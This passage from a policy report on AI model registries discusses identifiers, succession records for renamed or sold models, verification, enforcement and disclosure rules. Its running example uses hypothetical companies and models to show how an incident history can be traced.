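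If the largest model in a family has 100 billion parameters, a version with 125 billion would need a full submission, while one with 110 billion and similar training would need only a name. That makes sense for spotting leaps in capability, but it works less well for tracing harm, because the smaller update could be the one that gives dangerous advice about painkillers. The reviews are also infrequent for tracing harm. A new company name could take six months to reach the registry, which is longer than GPT-5.1 spent in ChatGPT.

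### Identifiers for AI scientists, weights and agents

*AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes a permanent number for each "AI scientist", a system that carries out research and writes papers about it. One such system has already published more than a dozen papers and been invited to review someone else's. Each number would link to at least one human operator's ORCID, a permanent researcher number. The public record would also include the underlying model's name and version and the date of creation.

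An AI scientist could change its name without losing its AICID number. But the operator decides whether a new underlying model needs a new number, so two operators could switch to the same model and one AI scientist would keep its publication history while the other started afresh. A reader could still connect the old and new numbers through the operator's ORCID if the operator stayed the same. Vidal and Monperrus have no rule for transferring an AI scientist to another operator.

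*AI Identification* (2026), an article in the journal *Sustainability*, bases the identifier on the model's weights. The developer hashes the weights, joins the result to a code for the company, and hashes the combination:

AI-ID = SHA-256(company code + SHA-256(weights))

The plus sign means the two pieces of text are joined end to end. People would use a second, readable code, such as US-0000000A-GPT-4O-20250613-3F7X-K9. The code lists the country, owner, model family, version, date, four characters from the hash of the weights, and a checksum to catch typing errors.

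Renaming a model does not change its AI-ID, but selling it creates problems. If the buyer registers the model under its own company code, the same weights get a completely different AI-ID, and the scheme does not require a link between the two. Both readable codes would contain the same four characters from the weights' hash, which might alert a careful investigator. If the buyer keeps the old AI-ID, the readable code still lists the seller as owner and may list the wrong country. The scheme's append-only log does help with accountability, since a retired model is given the status "X" and stays on record.

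*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) has the most thorough rule on renaming. It is an individual's draft for a possible internet standard, has no official standing, and covers AI agents, which act on their own. Each agent gets an identifier that contains no name, date or issuer. Names are separate "handles" that point to the identifier. Nobody may reassign or delete the identifier, even after the agent stops operating. The record Drake defines contains the identifier, its status, the registrar currently responsible for it and a history of the hardware or keys that prove control, but not the agent's owner or the model it runs on.

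An agent needs its own identifier, separate from its model's. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that many agents can run on identical weights and therefore share one hash. Their scheme keeps separate records of the model, the agent's behaviour, its cryptographic identity and the person responsible for it. If two pharmacies run DoseDesk on the same version of Wren with different instructions, an investigator needs one identifier for the weights and another for each pharmacy's setup.

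The proposals also differ on who should be accountable for a registered system. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a named human owner for every agent, along with a permanent identifier tied to the model version and the operator's configuration. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each registered system to one or more "legal persons", which include companies. A company seems the better choice for tracing harm, because employees leave and a claimant usually needs a company to sue. A named employee is still useful as a contact.

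### What the entries should contain

Some of the records a registry needs already exist inside AI companies, and a few are public. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered version names, but only two published a list of which version each alias currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in its API while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Seven of the nine companies also ran a chatbot, and none of them disclosed which dated version it was using.

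One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence, and the study covers only what outsiders can see. Better records still seem practical, since Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already identifies each one by a hash and keeps old versions available.

Open models are also hard to tell apart by name. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that only 3,471 of 52,227 language models (6.64%) had a version in their names.

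The table lists what a registry would need to trace a harm. Requirements marked "Inference" are not in any of these proposals but follow from cases such as Geolitica's sale.

| What to record | Reason | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent number for each company | Companies change names, and unrelated ones can have similar names | McKernon and colleagues ask for a national registration number; a cross-border code such as the Legal Entity Identifier is an inference |
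| A permanent number for each model, containing no name, owner or date | The number stays correct after a rename or sale | Drake, for agents; inference for models |
| A number and a hash for each version | An incident involves one version, not the whole family | *AI Identification* |
| Dated lists of names and aliases | A complaint may use a name that now means something else | Abraham and Bucknall look for alias lists; dated names for companies and models are an inference |
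| A number for each setup of a running service | Prompts, filters and tools can cause harm while the weights stay the same | *Who Governs the Machine?*, for agents |
| Links to parent models | A derived model may have its parent's faults | The EU's voluntary code of practice |
| A succession record for each merger or sale | A search for the new holder would otherwise miss the old history | Inference |
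| Incident reports that cite these numbers | Two reports can then be matched without comparing names | McKernon and colleagues suggest mapping incidents to registered models; citing the exact version is an inference |
| Closed entries that nobody can delete | People may claim years after a model or company has gone | Drake; *AI Identification* |

When a model version is retired, the registry should record on which platforms. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service scheduled its retirement for 10 September, as Abraham and Bucknall noted. A single "retired" status dated 20 April would have been wrong for Amazon's customers for 143 days.

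The identifier for a service's complete setup (its model, instructions, tools and settings) is probably the hardest item to get in full. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to build and run software, including 27 for AI models and agents. None produced a single hash of the complete setup by default, but 16 of the 27 gave each complete setup a version number. A registry could start with those version numbers and ask for hashes later.

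Azarang also describes a system whose records had the correct hashes but the wrong release name for twelve releases in a row. Anyone who searched by name would have found the wrong release, and the hashes alone would have meant nothing to a customer. A registry should therefore record both the release name and the hashes, and its software should flag any entry where they don't match.

Recording which model another was built from matters most for models that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that such models spread through channels ranging from Hugging Face to dark-web forums, and that knowing which model was involved in a harm can inform the response. If developers declare the parent model on the day of release, researchers don't have to infer it with tests.

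The registry should let people file an incident report when they are unsure which version was involved. If a customer knows only that she used "wren-latest" on 3 March, the version can be looked up in the dated alias list. If Marlow was switching versions that day, the report should cite both and note that only one of them answered her. If the reporter had to choose one, a wrong guess would add the incident to the wrong version's record and omit it from the right one.

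### What a succession record contains

A *succession record* is a dated entry that links an old company or model to the one that replaced it and gives the reason. For a sale, it needs the registry numbers of the buyer and seller, the date, the legal form of the deal and a list of what the seller transferred. The list should have separate entries for the weights, code, brand, customer contracts, staff and user data. The record should also show who holds the old versions and logs, because an investigator may need them and the buyer may not have taken them.

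Each item in an entry should cite a source, such as SoundThinking's statement about Geolitica's source code. If later evidence contradicts that statement, an editor can add the evidence beside it without rewriting the entry.

When companies merge, the registry should close the disappearing company's entry and link it to the survivor's. For a share purchase, it need only record the change of owner and the date, and for a non-exclusive licence, it need only note that another company may use the technology. If both of Character.AI's proposed deals close, the registry would need both a succession record for the platform's buyer and a separate licence note for Disney.

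Much of this information would have to be public for people to trace harm, but McKernon and colleagues want confidentiality because details of a model's design and dangerous capabilities could help competitors or criminals. That argument is strong for training methods and security measures, but it hardly applies to a company's former name or the date it sold a model. Parent links are less clear-cut because a company may prefer not to advertise that it built its product on somebody else's model, though Cursor's customers had a good reason to know.

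The registry would also need a wider scope. McKernon and colleagues set their example thresholds high enough to exclude every model released before 2024. A model would qualify if its training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, for instance, or 10²³ if it specialised in a high-risk field such as biological weapons. A pharmacy's chatbot could harm many people while falling far below both thresholds. One compromise is to require full entries from large developers and open a short entry for any other model once an incident report names it, which avoids registering every hobbyist's model. The short entry would start with whatever the reporter knew, and others could add the developer and parent later.

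### When a change needs a new entry

A registry needs a rule for deciding whether a change results in a new model, a new version or just a note. The rule below is an inference, though it draws on several of the proposals.

1. Are the weights different from those of every registered version? If not, add a dated note to the existing entry.
2. If they are different, did someone train a model from new starting weights, merge several models, or train the model further without being its registered holder? If so, open a new model entry and link it to any parents.
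3. In all other cases, open a new version entry under the existing model and link it to the version it came from.

| Change | Entry | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow fine-tunes Wren | New version | The new hash and the version it came from |
| Fennick fine-tunes Wren | New model | Fennick as developer, with Wren's version as the parent |
| Anyone compresses Wren | New version | Who compressed it, and how |
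| Marlow changes the system prompt | Note | The date and a new number for the setup |
| Marlow renames Wren | Note | A new line in the dated list of names |

Fine-tuning appears twice because the registered holder can answer for its own model's whole history, while fine-tuning by an outsider adds a second developer. A compressed model gets a version entry, whoever compressed it, because it normally behaves much like the original but could have lost or gained a fault. Often only the company running the copy knows that it has been compressed. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the numerical precision at which it ran each model.

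Under the rule, nobody has to judge whether a change is "substantial", as medical-device makers and aviation authorities must do case by case. *AI Identification* would instead use a similarity score that compares the bytes of the two model files. The model would keep its AI-ID unless the difference was large enough to require a new registration. But the paper concedes that compressing the model, or even changing its file format, can move the score when the model's behaviour has hardly changed. A small edit to a few damaging weights might barely move it. Keeping the old AI-ID after a small change also defeats the purpose of the hash, because the hash on record no longer matches the file in use.

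Abraham and Bucknall prefer to look at behaviour. Under their proposal, a jump in capability, a marked change in what the model refuses to do, or a new dangerous ability would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a large, fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as the system prompt or a filter, would require a logged disclosure within a set time. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and accept that developers could tune a model to the test prompts while its behaviour on other prompts drifted.

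These triggers are compatible with a rule based on weights, because the weights can determine what kind of entry a change gets while the change in behaviour determines how much testing it needs. Suppose Marlow adds one line to Wren's system prompt, and Wren starts recommending doses that it used to refuse to discuss. The change gets a note in the registry, since the weights are the same, but the refusal trigger requires Marlow to test the whole service again.

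A note is suitable even for a change that can do great damage, such as the update that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler. The word "note" sounds minor, but each note has its own number, so an incident report can cite it directly. A new model entry for that update would have led readers to think Grok had new weights, and it would have separated the posts from Grok's earlier history.

The rule would also produce many version entries, 365 a year for a developer that put a retrained model into service every day. This is manageable if the developer's release software files them automatically and the duty covers only versions that people use, not every copy saved during training. Sorting mistakes would do limited damage. If Marlow wrongly filed a retrained Wren as a new model, the parent link would still lead a search to the old incidents.

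### From Wren to Calla

In this example, C stands for a company, M for a model, V for a version, I for an incident and S for a succession record. Marlow sells its model Wren to a new company called Ashlock. A third company, Oriel Health, later fine-tunes the model.

The last two columns show how many incidents a person finds by searching for the model's latest name. Both registries keep dated names and parent links. The registry without succession records lets Ashlock register the model it bought as a new one, with no link to the seller.

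| Event | Entries added or changed | Found with succession records | Found without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February: Marlow Compute releases Wren | C1 "Marlow Compute"; M1 "Wren", held by C1; V1, a version of M1 | "Wren": 0 | "Wren": 0 |
| 3 March: a patient bleeds after bad advice | I1, citing V1 | "Wren": 1 | "Wren": 1 |
| 20 April: the same advice harms a patient abroad, through another product | I2, citing V1 | "Wren": 2 | "Wren": 2 |
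| 1 June: Marlow becomes Plover Systems, and Wren becomes Heron | C1 gains the name "Plover Systems"; M1 gains the name "Heron"; the old names get end dates | "Heron": 2 | "Heron": 2 |
| 15 July: Plover trains the model further | V2, a version of M1 made from V1; V1 closes | "Heron": 2, both on V1 | "Heron": 2, both on V1 |
| 1 September: Plover sells the model to Ashlock, which calls it Kestrel | C2 "Ashlock"; S1, moving M1 from C1 to C2; M1 gains the name "Kestrel" | "Kestrel": 2, both on V1 while C1 held the model | "Kestrel": 0 |
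| 10 November: Oriel Health fine-tunes Kestrel and sells the result as Calla | C3 "Oriel Health"; M2 "Calla", held by C3; V3, a version of M2 with V2 as its parent | "Calla": 0 of its own, 2 in its ancestry | "Calla": 0 |

The name changes in June cause no problems in either registry, because the dated lists connect the new names to the old ones. In September, the history disappears from the registry without succession records. Calla's parent link there leads only to Ashlock's new entry, so Oriel's customers lose the history too, even though Oriel declared the parent correctly.

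Comparing hashes would have revealed the link only if Ashlock had registered V2's weights unchanged, but a succession record can show it even if the weights have changed.

The links also lead from old names to current ones. The patient harmed on 3 March knows only the name Wren. With succession records, she can search for it and find that Marlow held the model on that date and is now called Plover Systems, and that Ashlock sells a later version as Kestrel. She can then ask Plover for its logs and warn Ashlock about the fault. If Plover later dissolves, the registry records the date C1 closed and keeps the whole chain searchable.

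A hospital thinking of buying Calla should treat its result as a reason to test for the fault, which further training by Plover or Oriel may have removed.

### What happened and who must pay

S1 records that Ashlock acquired the model from Plover on 1 September, but this doesn't make Ashlock liable for the injury in March. Liability depends on the rules on successor liability, and S1 is accurate however a court decides. Parent links don't establish liability either. Calla's entry should list the two incidents under its ancestor so that readers don't attribute them to Oriel.

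Designers of other registers have also separated recording from judging. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) describes Lorenz's plan for a national AI register in Germany that would document legal and ethical reviews without conducting them. Drake likewise wants the agent registry to record that an agent is the same one as before, and to leave judgments about its behaviour to others. A registry that decided blame would have to hold hearings and consult experts, and companies would contest its entries. A registry that records dated events can act quickly, because a contract or a filing at the company register is often enough evidence.

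The separation can't be complete, because a history makes it harder for people to claim they didn't know about a problem. Once S1 connects Kestrel to two reports of bleeding, Ashlock will struggle to argue that it had never heard of the fault. If a third patient is harmed in October, her lawyer will cite that connection. Some buyers may offer less for a model with such a record, and some sellers will resist filing one.

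Companies would have a better reason to resist filing if it meant admitting liability. A law could provide that filing a succession record does not admit liability, while still letting courts use the dates in it as evidence. If a court later decides that Ashlock must pay the patient harmed in March, the registry can add the judgment to I1 without changing S1.

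## Checking, enforcing and disputing registry entries

A developer can try to hide its bad history by filing a false succession record or none at all. The registrar, the office that runs the registry, needs ways to check entries, make companies file them and correct mistakes, including its own.

### What each check costs and misses

Suppose Ashlock registers Kestrel as a model it trained from scratch and doesn't mention buying it from Plover Systems. The registrar can check the entry in five ways.

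| Check | What it can catch | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Invented people and stolen names | Free to the filer in the UK; the registrar has to run the system | A real person whom the true owner pays to sign |
| Company registers | Wrong names, closed companies, unreported mergers | Low where registers are open | Most asset sales; owners in places that keep their names secret |
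| Court records | Bankruptcy sales and disputes over ownership | Staff time, sometimes small fees | Private sales and sealed files |
| Shared staff, addresses and infrastructure | An old business under a new name | Staff time to rule out innocent matches | A business that has changed all of them |
| Model tests | Undeclared copies and descendants | Often little computing, but many tests need the weights | Most distilled models and some heavily altered ones |

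The UK has the most recent evidence on identity checks. Its company register had accepted some 800 fake companies, including restaurants in the stolen names of celebrity chefs, according to Biometric Update's *Companies House takes new measures to fraud fight but not biometric IDV*. Directors and owners now have to prove their identity, which they can do for free with an app, by answering security questions online, or at a post office (Companies House, 2025). Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that about 90% of live companies had complied after a year. The checks had also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and revealed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for owners. Many of these errors may have been honest mistakes, but a claimant still needs the right address to deliver court papers.

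The checks are cheap to evade. The fraud expert Graham Barrow told The Times that some people accept £500 to become a "ghost director" for somebody else's company, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live*. That would be a trivial expense for a buyer that can afford a model like Kestrel.

A company register would be more useful in Ashlock's case. If it shows that Ashlock was formed ten days before it released Kestrel, Ashlock probably didn't train the model from scratch. Court records wouldn't help, because Plover sold the model privately. If Plover had sold it in a bankruptcy, the court's file would normally include the sale contract.

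The registrar could also look for links between Ashlock and Plover, much as US regulators do with trucking firms. The best evidence would be something that unrelated companies seldom share, such as a signing key, a payment account or several engineers. Sharing a cloud provider, or the address of an agent that has set up thousands of companies, is almost no evidence of a link.

A model test could then compare Kestrel with Plover's last version of Heron. Such tests can wrongly match unrelated models, so the registrar should respond to a match by requesting Ashlock's training records, not by changing its entry. The registrar would need a legal power to demand those records. Companies House has a similar power to query a filing and ask for supporting evidence.

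Running software checks first keeps the work manageable, because officers investigate only the filings that are flagged. Suppose the registry gets 1,000 filings a year, software flags 50, and each inquiry takes an officer two days. The inquiries would take 100 working days, less than half of one person's year. Investigating all 1,000 filings would need about nine people.

### Making companies file

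A daily fine, such as New York's $1,000, works reasonably well against late paperwork because the amount grows until the company files. It gives a company a reason to correct an error once somebody finds it, but little reason to avoid making it.

Daily fines also work only if officials impose them. Sponsors of US clinical trials can be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting results late, yet almost 55% of the trials in one sample were in breach. As of early 2020, officials had not punished anyone. But registration can improve accuracy even without frequent fines. US hedge funds, for example, misreported less after a rule required them to register.

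McKernon and colleagues' 2024 proposal would let the registry fine a developer a share of its annual turnover or a fixed amount each day. It doesn't set a percentage, but it cites EU data-protection law, which allows fines of up to 4%. The table compares a 4% fine with a year of New York's daily fines.

| Developer's annual turnover | $1,000 a day for a year | 4% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $365,000 | $24 million |
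| $20 million | $365,000 | $800,000 |
| Nothing, because the company is new | $365,000 | Nothing |

A fine set as a share of turnover gives a large developer a serious reason to file without ruining a small one. However, a corporate group could avoid the fine by putting its model in a company with no revenue. The law could prevent this by counting the whole group's turnover and setting a minimum fine.

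McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly by requiring customers to check that a model is registered, much as banks must check who their customers are. Developers who didn't register would then lose sales. Fines would be a secondary method. The registry would provide a public search page and a digital certificate, and the duty to check could begin six to twelve months after the registry opened. McKernon and colleagues expect this duty to work best between businesses, since prosecuting every member of the public who used an unregistered chatbot would waste public money.

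In the pharmacy case, Fennick would ask Marlow for Wren's registration number before signing a contract. But if only models above a certain size have to register, Fennick couldn't tell whether a missing number was a violation, so it would need a written guarantee from Marlow that Wren fell below the threshold. The certificate wouldn't protect Fennick from a false entry either, because it shows only that Marlow filed one.

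The 2023 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, and would remove a model from the registry at least when its developer's disclosures were inadequate or deceptive. These rules would give developers a strong reason to file accurately. But removing Wren would also force every pharmacy using it to stop at once, so a registrar would probably hesitate to remove it for anything short of blatant fraud. Companies House plans a milder measure for people who miss the deadline for proving their identity, which is to add a note to the public register. An AI registry could add similar notes and leave bans to a court. Either way, it should keep the entry searchable.

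Neither registry proposal uses the sale of a model as a chance to enforce registration. A court that approves a bankruptcy sale could require the seller to file a succession record, and arrange for someone to keep the old versions and logs, before the deal closes. The buyer and seller both want to close quickly, and filing would cost almost nothing compared with the sale price. Competition authorities could set the same condition for mergers, but US law requires advance notice only of deals worth well over $100 million, and many smaller sales need nobody's approval. For those, the law could keep the seller registered as the model's holder, with all the holder's duties, until the seller files the transfer. Plover would then have its own reason to report the sale to Ashlock.

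### Objections to registration

**Burden on small developers.** Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warned that licensing could end up "disproportionately burdening less-resourced actors" and that many of its concerns "also apply to registration, disclosure, and auditing proposals". A large developer can write software to file its releases, while a team of two may have to fill in forms by hand. The registry can reduce this burden by providing free filing software and by asking most small developers for nothing until an incident report names their model. New York already charges only large developers for the cost of running its system.

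A US federal registry would face another limit on paperwork. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people identical questions, and must estimate how long the answers will take and what they will cost. This gives small developers some protection, but it would also delay adding any field that the registry turned out to need.

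**Evasion.** Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that "malicious actors can simply ignore the licensing requirements". They wrote that as training gets cheaper, more people can build a given model, and policing them all would take extraordinary government powers. They were discussing licences to build advanced models, but anyone willing to ignore a licence would also ignore a registry.

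Hadfield and colleagues concede that most of those who comply will mean no harm, but think a refusal to register would show the authorities whom to examine more closely. Full compliance also matters less for a registry meant to trace harm than for a licence meant to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them. Most companies like Marlow and Fennick have customers, contracts and bank accounts, so they can't easily ignore the law, and the registry can record their history even if criminals don't register.

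Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would concentrate the market in a few companies. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could enforce licensing, since a rule that everyone ignores can't shut out small competitors. Both claims could be partly true if honest small firms paid to comply and dishonest ones didn't, which is another reason to keep registration cheap.

Carpenter (2024) listed "the difficulty of defining the regulated product" among the reasons that approval rules like those for medicines may suit advanced AI poorly. A regulator that approves a model must decide exactly what it has approved and when a change cancels the approval. A registry can record every version without anyone deciding whether it is safe, so a poor definition does less damage. The problem returns if the law requires registration only for models above a threshold, because developers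 may design their models to fall just below it.

**Trade secrets.** A registry for tracing harm does not need most of the technical details that McKernon and colleagues want to keep confidential. The main exception is the link to a parent model, which a developer may regard as a trade secret. The registrar could keep that link confidential at first and publish it when an incident report cites the model or its parent.

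**Owners' privacy.** The EU's top court has found that giving everyone access to owners' details can violate their right to privacy. An AI registry could publish an owner's name and share of the company but keep the home address and date of birth private. The UK lets people apply to have their personal details protected, and an AI registry could let owners apply to have their names hidden if publication would put them in danger.

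**Security.** In March 2026 a user of Companies House's filing website found a way into other companies' private dashboards. *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking* (Neidle, 2026) describes the steps. The user logged in, asked to file for another company and, when the site requested that company's code, pressed the "back" key a few times. The site then displayed the other company's dashboard, including directors' home addresses and full dates of birth. Companies House confirmed that an intruder could also have filed accounts or changed the directors.

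The flaw had existed since October 2025. Companies House had no reports of misuse and believed that nobody could have copied the data in bulk. It also said that only logged-in users could exploit the flaw, but Neidle replied that anyone could become one by forming a company for £100. For about four months, the agency was checking directors' identities while a stranger could have filed in their place.

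A similar flaw in an AI registry could let someone transfer Wren's history to an innocent company. Neidle's source tested the UK flaw by changing an address with permission, and the confirmation email went to the person making the change, not the record's owner. An AI registry should send every confirmation to the contact already on file and wait perhaps ten days before a transfer takes effect. It should also log who viewed and changed each entry. These measures wouldn't stop every attack, so it would be safest not to collect sensitive information the registry doesn't need.

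If a registry links a company to another company's history by mistake, the company can lose a contract long before anyone removes the link. But customers and journalists already confuse companies with similar names, and a company that loses business this way may never learn why. A registry at least gives it one place to see the false link and challenge it.

**Too much power for the regulator.** Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture", in which leading companies gain influence over the rules meant to control them. A registry carries less of this risk if the registrar can't refuse a complete filing or judge whether a model is safe. Critics may argue that these limits won't last. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they say it could later support licensing, limits on access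 to models and mandatory off switches. The law creating the registry can require new legislation before the regulator gains any such power, though a later legislature could still grant it.

### Models that are hard to register

Suppose an account called "quietfox" publishes the weights of a model named Tansy on a sharing site and then disappears. If Tansy were large enough to need registration, Hadfield and colleagues' rule would forbid people from using it, because nobody could register it on the developer's behalf. Law-abiding users would have to stop using it, but other people would keep sharing copies.

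A better rule would let the registrar or any user open an entry that lists the developer as unknown and records the file's hash, the account name and the date. A company that builds a product on Tansy would then register its own product and name Tansy as the parent. Anyone who later claims to have made Tansy should have to prove it, for example by signing a message with the key that signed the original file. Without this requirement, a rival could name an innocent company as the developer.

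If a model's developer is known but has dissolved, the model's entry should show that it has no current holder and list who has the training records, if anyone does. The registrar can then at least warn companies that have declared the model as a parent.

A registrar can rarely inspect a foreign developer's office and may struggle to collect a fine abroad. It has more power over local customers, cloud companies and app stores, so a duty on customers would work better than a fine on the developer. The registrar could also require the developer to appoint a local representative who can receive court papers, as the EU's AI Act already does for many providers outside the EU, but the representative may hold that role in name only.

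McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries could accept each other's registrations, which would save developers from filing the same details repeatedly. But developers with something to hide might then register in the country that checks least. Each shared entry should therefore show which registrar accepted it and what that registrar checked.

Models that a company uses only internally are probably the hardest to cover. McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public deployment, so these models would go unregistered. New York's ban also covers developing a frontier model, so it can apply to a large developer that never releases one, but the disclosure statement doesn't describe the model. If Halden's insurance business used a private model to reject claims, a customer would get a refusal letter that didn't name the model, and no outsider could send the model test questions.

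A workable rule might require companies to keep version logs for any internal model that makes decisions about outsiders, and to file a confidential entry after a serious incident. The registrar would have to rely on inspections and on employees to report missing entries, because internal models have no outside customers who could demand a registration number.

### How to correct an entry

A user might ask the registry to link Marlow Analytics, the crop-forecasting firm with no connection to Marlow Compute, to the pharmacy incident because the two firms' names are similar.

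1. **Notice.** On 2 June the registrar sends the proposed link and the evidence for it to both companies. If people may be in danger, the link can appear at once with the label "unconfirmed".
2. **Reply.** Marlow Analytics has until 16 June to respond. It sends its company number and points out that it has never made a chatbot. If the link is already public, the label changes to "disputed" and the reply appears beside it.
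3. **Decision and dated amendment.** By 30 June the registrar rejects the link and records the date and reason. The link stays in the registry's history, but searches and incident counts leave it out. Everyone who has signed up for alerts about either company receives the correction.
4. **Appeal.** Either company, or the injured patient, has 30 days to appeal to a tribunal that is independent of the registrar.

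Whoever proposes a link should have to prove it, because Marlow Analytics can't easily prove it had nothing to do with a model it has never seen. A hospital that checks the registry on 17 June would see both the accusation and the answer, which is fairer than a bare count of incidents. Marlow could still lose the contract that day if the hospital didn't read the answer, so links with weak evidence should stay private until the registrar decides.

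Patients need a right of appeal because the registrar could also remove a correct link. Companies could abuse the process too. If Plover disputed every true link, it might keep its whole record labelled "disputed" for years. The label should therefore be removed once the registrar decides, and a second challenge should require new evidence.

Penalties can follow a similar sequence. Companies House starts with reminders and a chance to respond, and moves to fines or prosecution if the person still doesn't comply. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the first prosecutions in September 2026, ten months after the checks became compulsory. That is slow for a fast-moving industry, but companies should have a chance to fix honest mistakes before they are taken to court.

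### What the public should see

The two registry proposals keep nearly everything confidential. McKernon and colleagues propose a public search page. That is enough for a customer who has to avoid unregistered models, but a patient trying to find out what happened to Wren needs to see Wren's history.

| Information | Public | Only for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Current and former names, registration number, address for court papers | Staff contacts |
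| Owners | Names and shares, unless publication would endanger someone | Home addresses, full dates of birth, identity documents |
| Model | Names, versions, hashes and dates | Training methods and security measures, if the registry collects them at all |
| Parent model | If the developer has disclosed it, or an incident report cites either model | In other cases |
| Sale or merger | Buyer, seller, date and what changed hands | Price and other commercial terms |
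| Incident | Date, type of harm, version and state of any dispute | Patients' names, medical records and chats |
| Internal model | That an entry exists, once an investigation confirms harm to outsiders | Everything else |

Some people will have good reason to see a confidential field. A researcher studying how a fault spreads, for example, needs parent links. These people could apply for access, as journalists can for the EU's ownership registers, but under a broader test that also covers people tracing the cause of an injury.
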